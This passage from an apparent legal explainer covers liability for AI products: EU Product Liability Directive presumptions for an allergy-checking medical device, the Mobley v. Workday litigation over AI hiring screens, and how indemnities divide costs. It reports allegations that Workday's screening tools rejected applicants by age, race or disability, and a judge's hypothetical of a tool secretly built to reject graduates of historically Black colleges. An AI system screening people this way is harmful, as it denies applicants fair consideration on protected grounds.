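The patient initially has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the companies she is suing to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require the companies to compile new documents in an understandable form, and it can restrict who sees trade secrets. But the Directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties. If the host has the only useful log and she hasn't sued the host, whether she can get the log depends on national law.

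In some situations the court then has to presume part of her case.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The device maker fails to disclose evidence as ordered | A defect |
| The device breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| The device obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | A defect |
| The device is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The causal link |
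| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and she shows that a defect or link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

The companies can rebut all of these presumptions. The last is probably the most useful to her, because the Directive's introductory text mentions machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of complexity. She wouldn't have to explain how the model works. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive" difficulty, according to Reed Smith, though the Directive may not permit this.

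She could still lose if the court finds that the device was not defective. If it finds 99.5% of recorded allergies, the maker can argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfection and that hers was among the one in 200 it misses. Her best answer is that courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. A court would probably also want to know whether the device tends to miss allergies recorded the way hers was, which reruns could test.

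Missing logs don't always help the injured person. Introductory text in the Directive says a court should presume a defect if a product lacks the logging equipment that the law requires. That presumption doesn't cover a device that made proper logs which the maker lawfully deleted after six months. The maker can't disclose those logs, yet people can generally claim for ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. A device maker that expects to win on the facts has good reason to keep its logs much longer than the minimum.

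### Can the supplier itself discriminate?

In the US, *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether a software supplier can be liable for discrimination when its customers make the final decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

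In her July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims against Workday proceed, despite its argument that it was only a software vendor. US employment discrimination laws also cover an employer's "agent", and she found it plausible that employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting candidates. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, where the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision.

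She also asked what would happen if a vendor secretly built its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so unless agents could be liable, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. That is a strong argument for her reading, even though she dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. The remaining claims allege that the tools put some groups at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

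In June 2026 she added that under California law, Workday's liability as an agent doesn't depend on whether its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

The applicants have had more trouble getting evidence. In May 2026, the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the applicants hadn't shown that Workday controlled it. CDF Labor Law (2026) quotes the contract clause behind this ruling, which gives each customer ownership of its content. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that some of those customers had told the applicants to get the data from Workday. The court also let Workday withhold its bias tests, because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice.

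The data is stored on Workday's servers, so the district judge asked for a fresh look at whether Workday possesses it. A July ruling found that it does not, because the data is in password-protected customer accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to access freely. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, concludes that an employer can't rely on its vendor's tests and needs its own evidence that its screening is fair.

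More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the applicants' request for wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is "no evidence" that its AI ever scored them, and that the applicants' expert didn't analyse age because the data the applicants obtained doesn't include it. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

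Workday may be right about many of the 15,000, since each employer chooses which features to switch on. The restrictions on its access also protect applicants' privacy. But it is uncomfortable that a supplier can cite missing evidence when some of it may be on the supplier's own servers, where it has no legal right to look. The applicants can demand records from the employers instead, but they have to deal with each one separately.

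The case doesn't settle anything for lenders, because different laws apply to credit. The US rules on equal credit cover anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions, so an applicant could try a similar argument against the maker of loan software that recommends refusals. That argument would be harder to use against the model developer, because no bank has delegated anything to it.

### What an indemnity can move

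An indemnity decides which company ends up paying. Suppose a fault in the model costs the bank €500,000 in compensation and repeat checks. The software company has agreed to indemnify the bank for up to €200,000, and the host has agreed to pay the software company up to €20,000. The bank then pays €300,000, the software company €180,000 and the host €20,000. The developer, which may have known about the fault, pays nothing unless its own contract with the host requires it to.

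If the same fault hits 40 banks, the software company could owe €8 million but recover only €20,000. A bank should therefore check the company's insurance as well as the wording of the indemnity.

None of these limits binds the injured patient. Under the Product Liability Directive, companies can't reduce their liability to her by contract, and national law can't cap it. If she is owed €400,000, she can claim all of it from the developer, even if its contract with the device maker limits its liability to €60,000. The two companies can then dispute how to divide the cost. The Directive also lets a small software maker agree with the manufacturer using its software that the manufacturer won't try to recover the money from it, but the patient can still sue the small company.

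An indemnity cannot relieve a company of its duties to a regulator. A software company can promise to reimburse a bank for the cost of an investigation, but the bank still has to answer the regulator's questions and correct its lending. Courts in some countries may also refuse to enforce a promise to pay someone else's fine.

An indemnity may also be hard to collect. If it covers only losses caused by the supplier's part of the system, the bank has to show that the model misread the accounts and that neither the bank's own policy document nor its loan officer was to blame. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their supplier contracts give them access to the information they may need to defend against a product liability claim. The bank should ask for the same access to support its own claims, and ask the supplier to promise to keep the records until the deadline for claims has passed.
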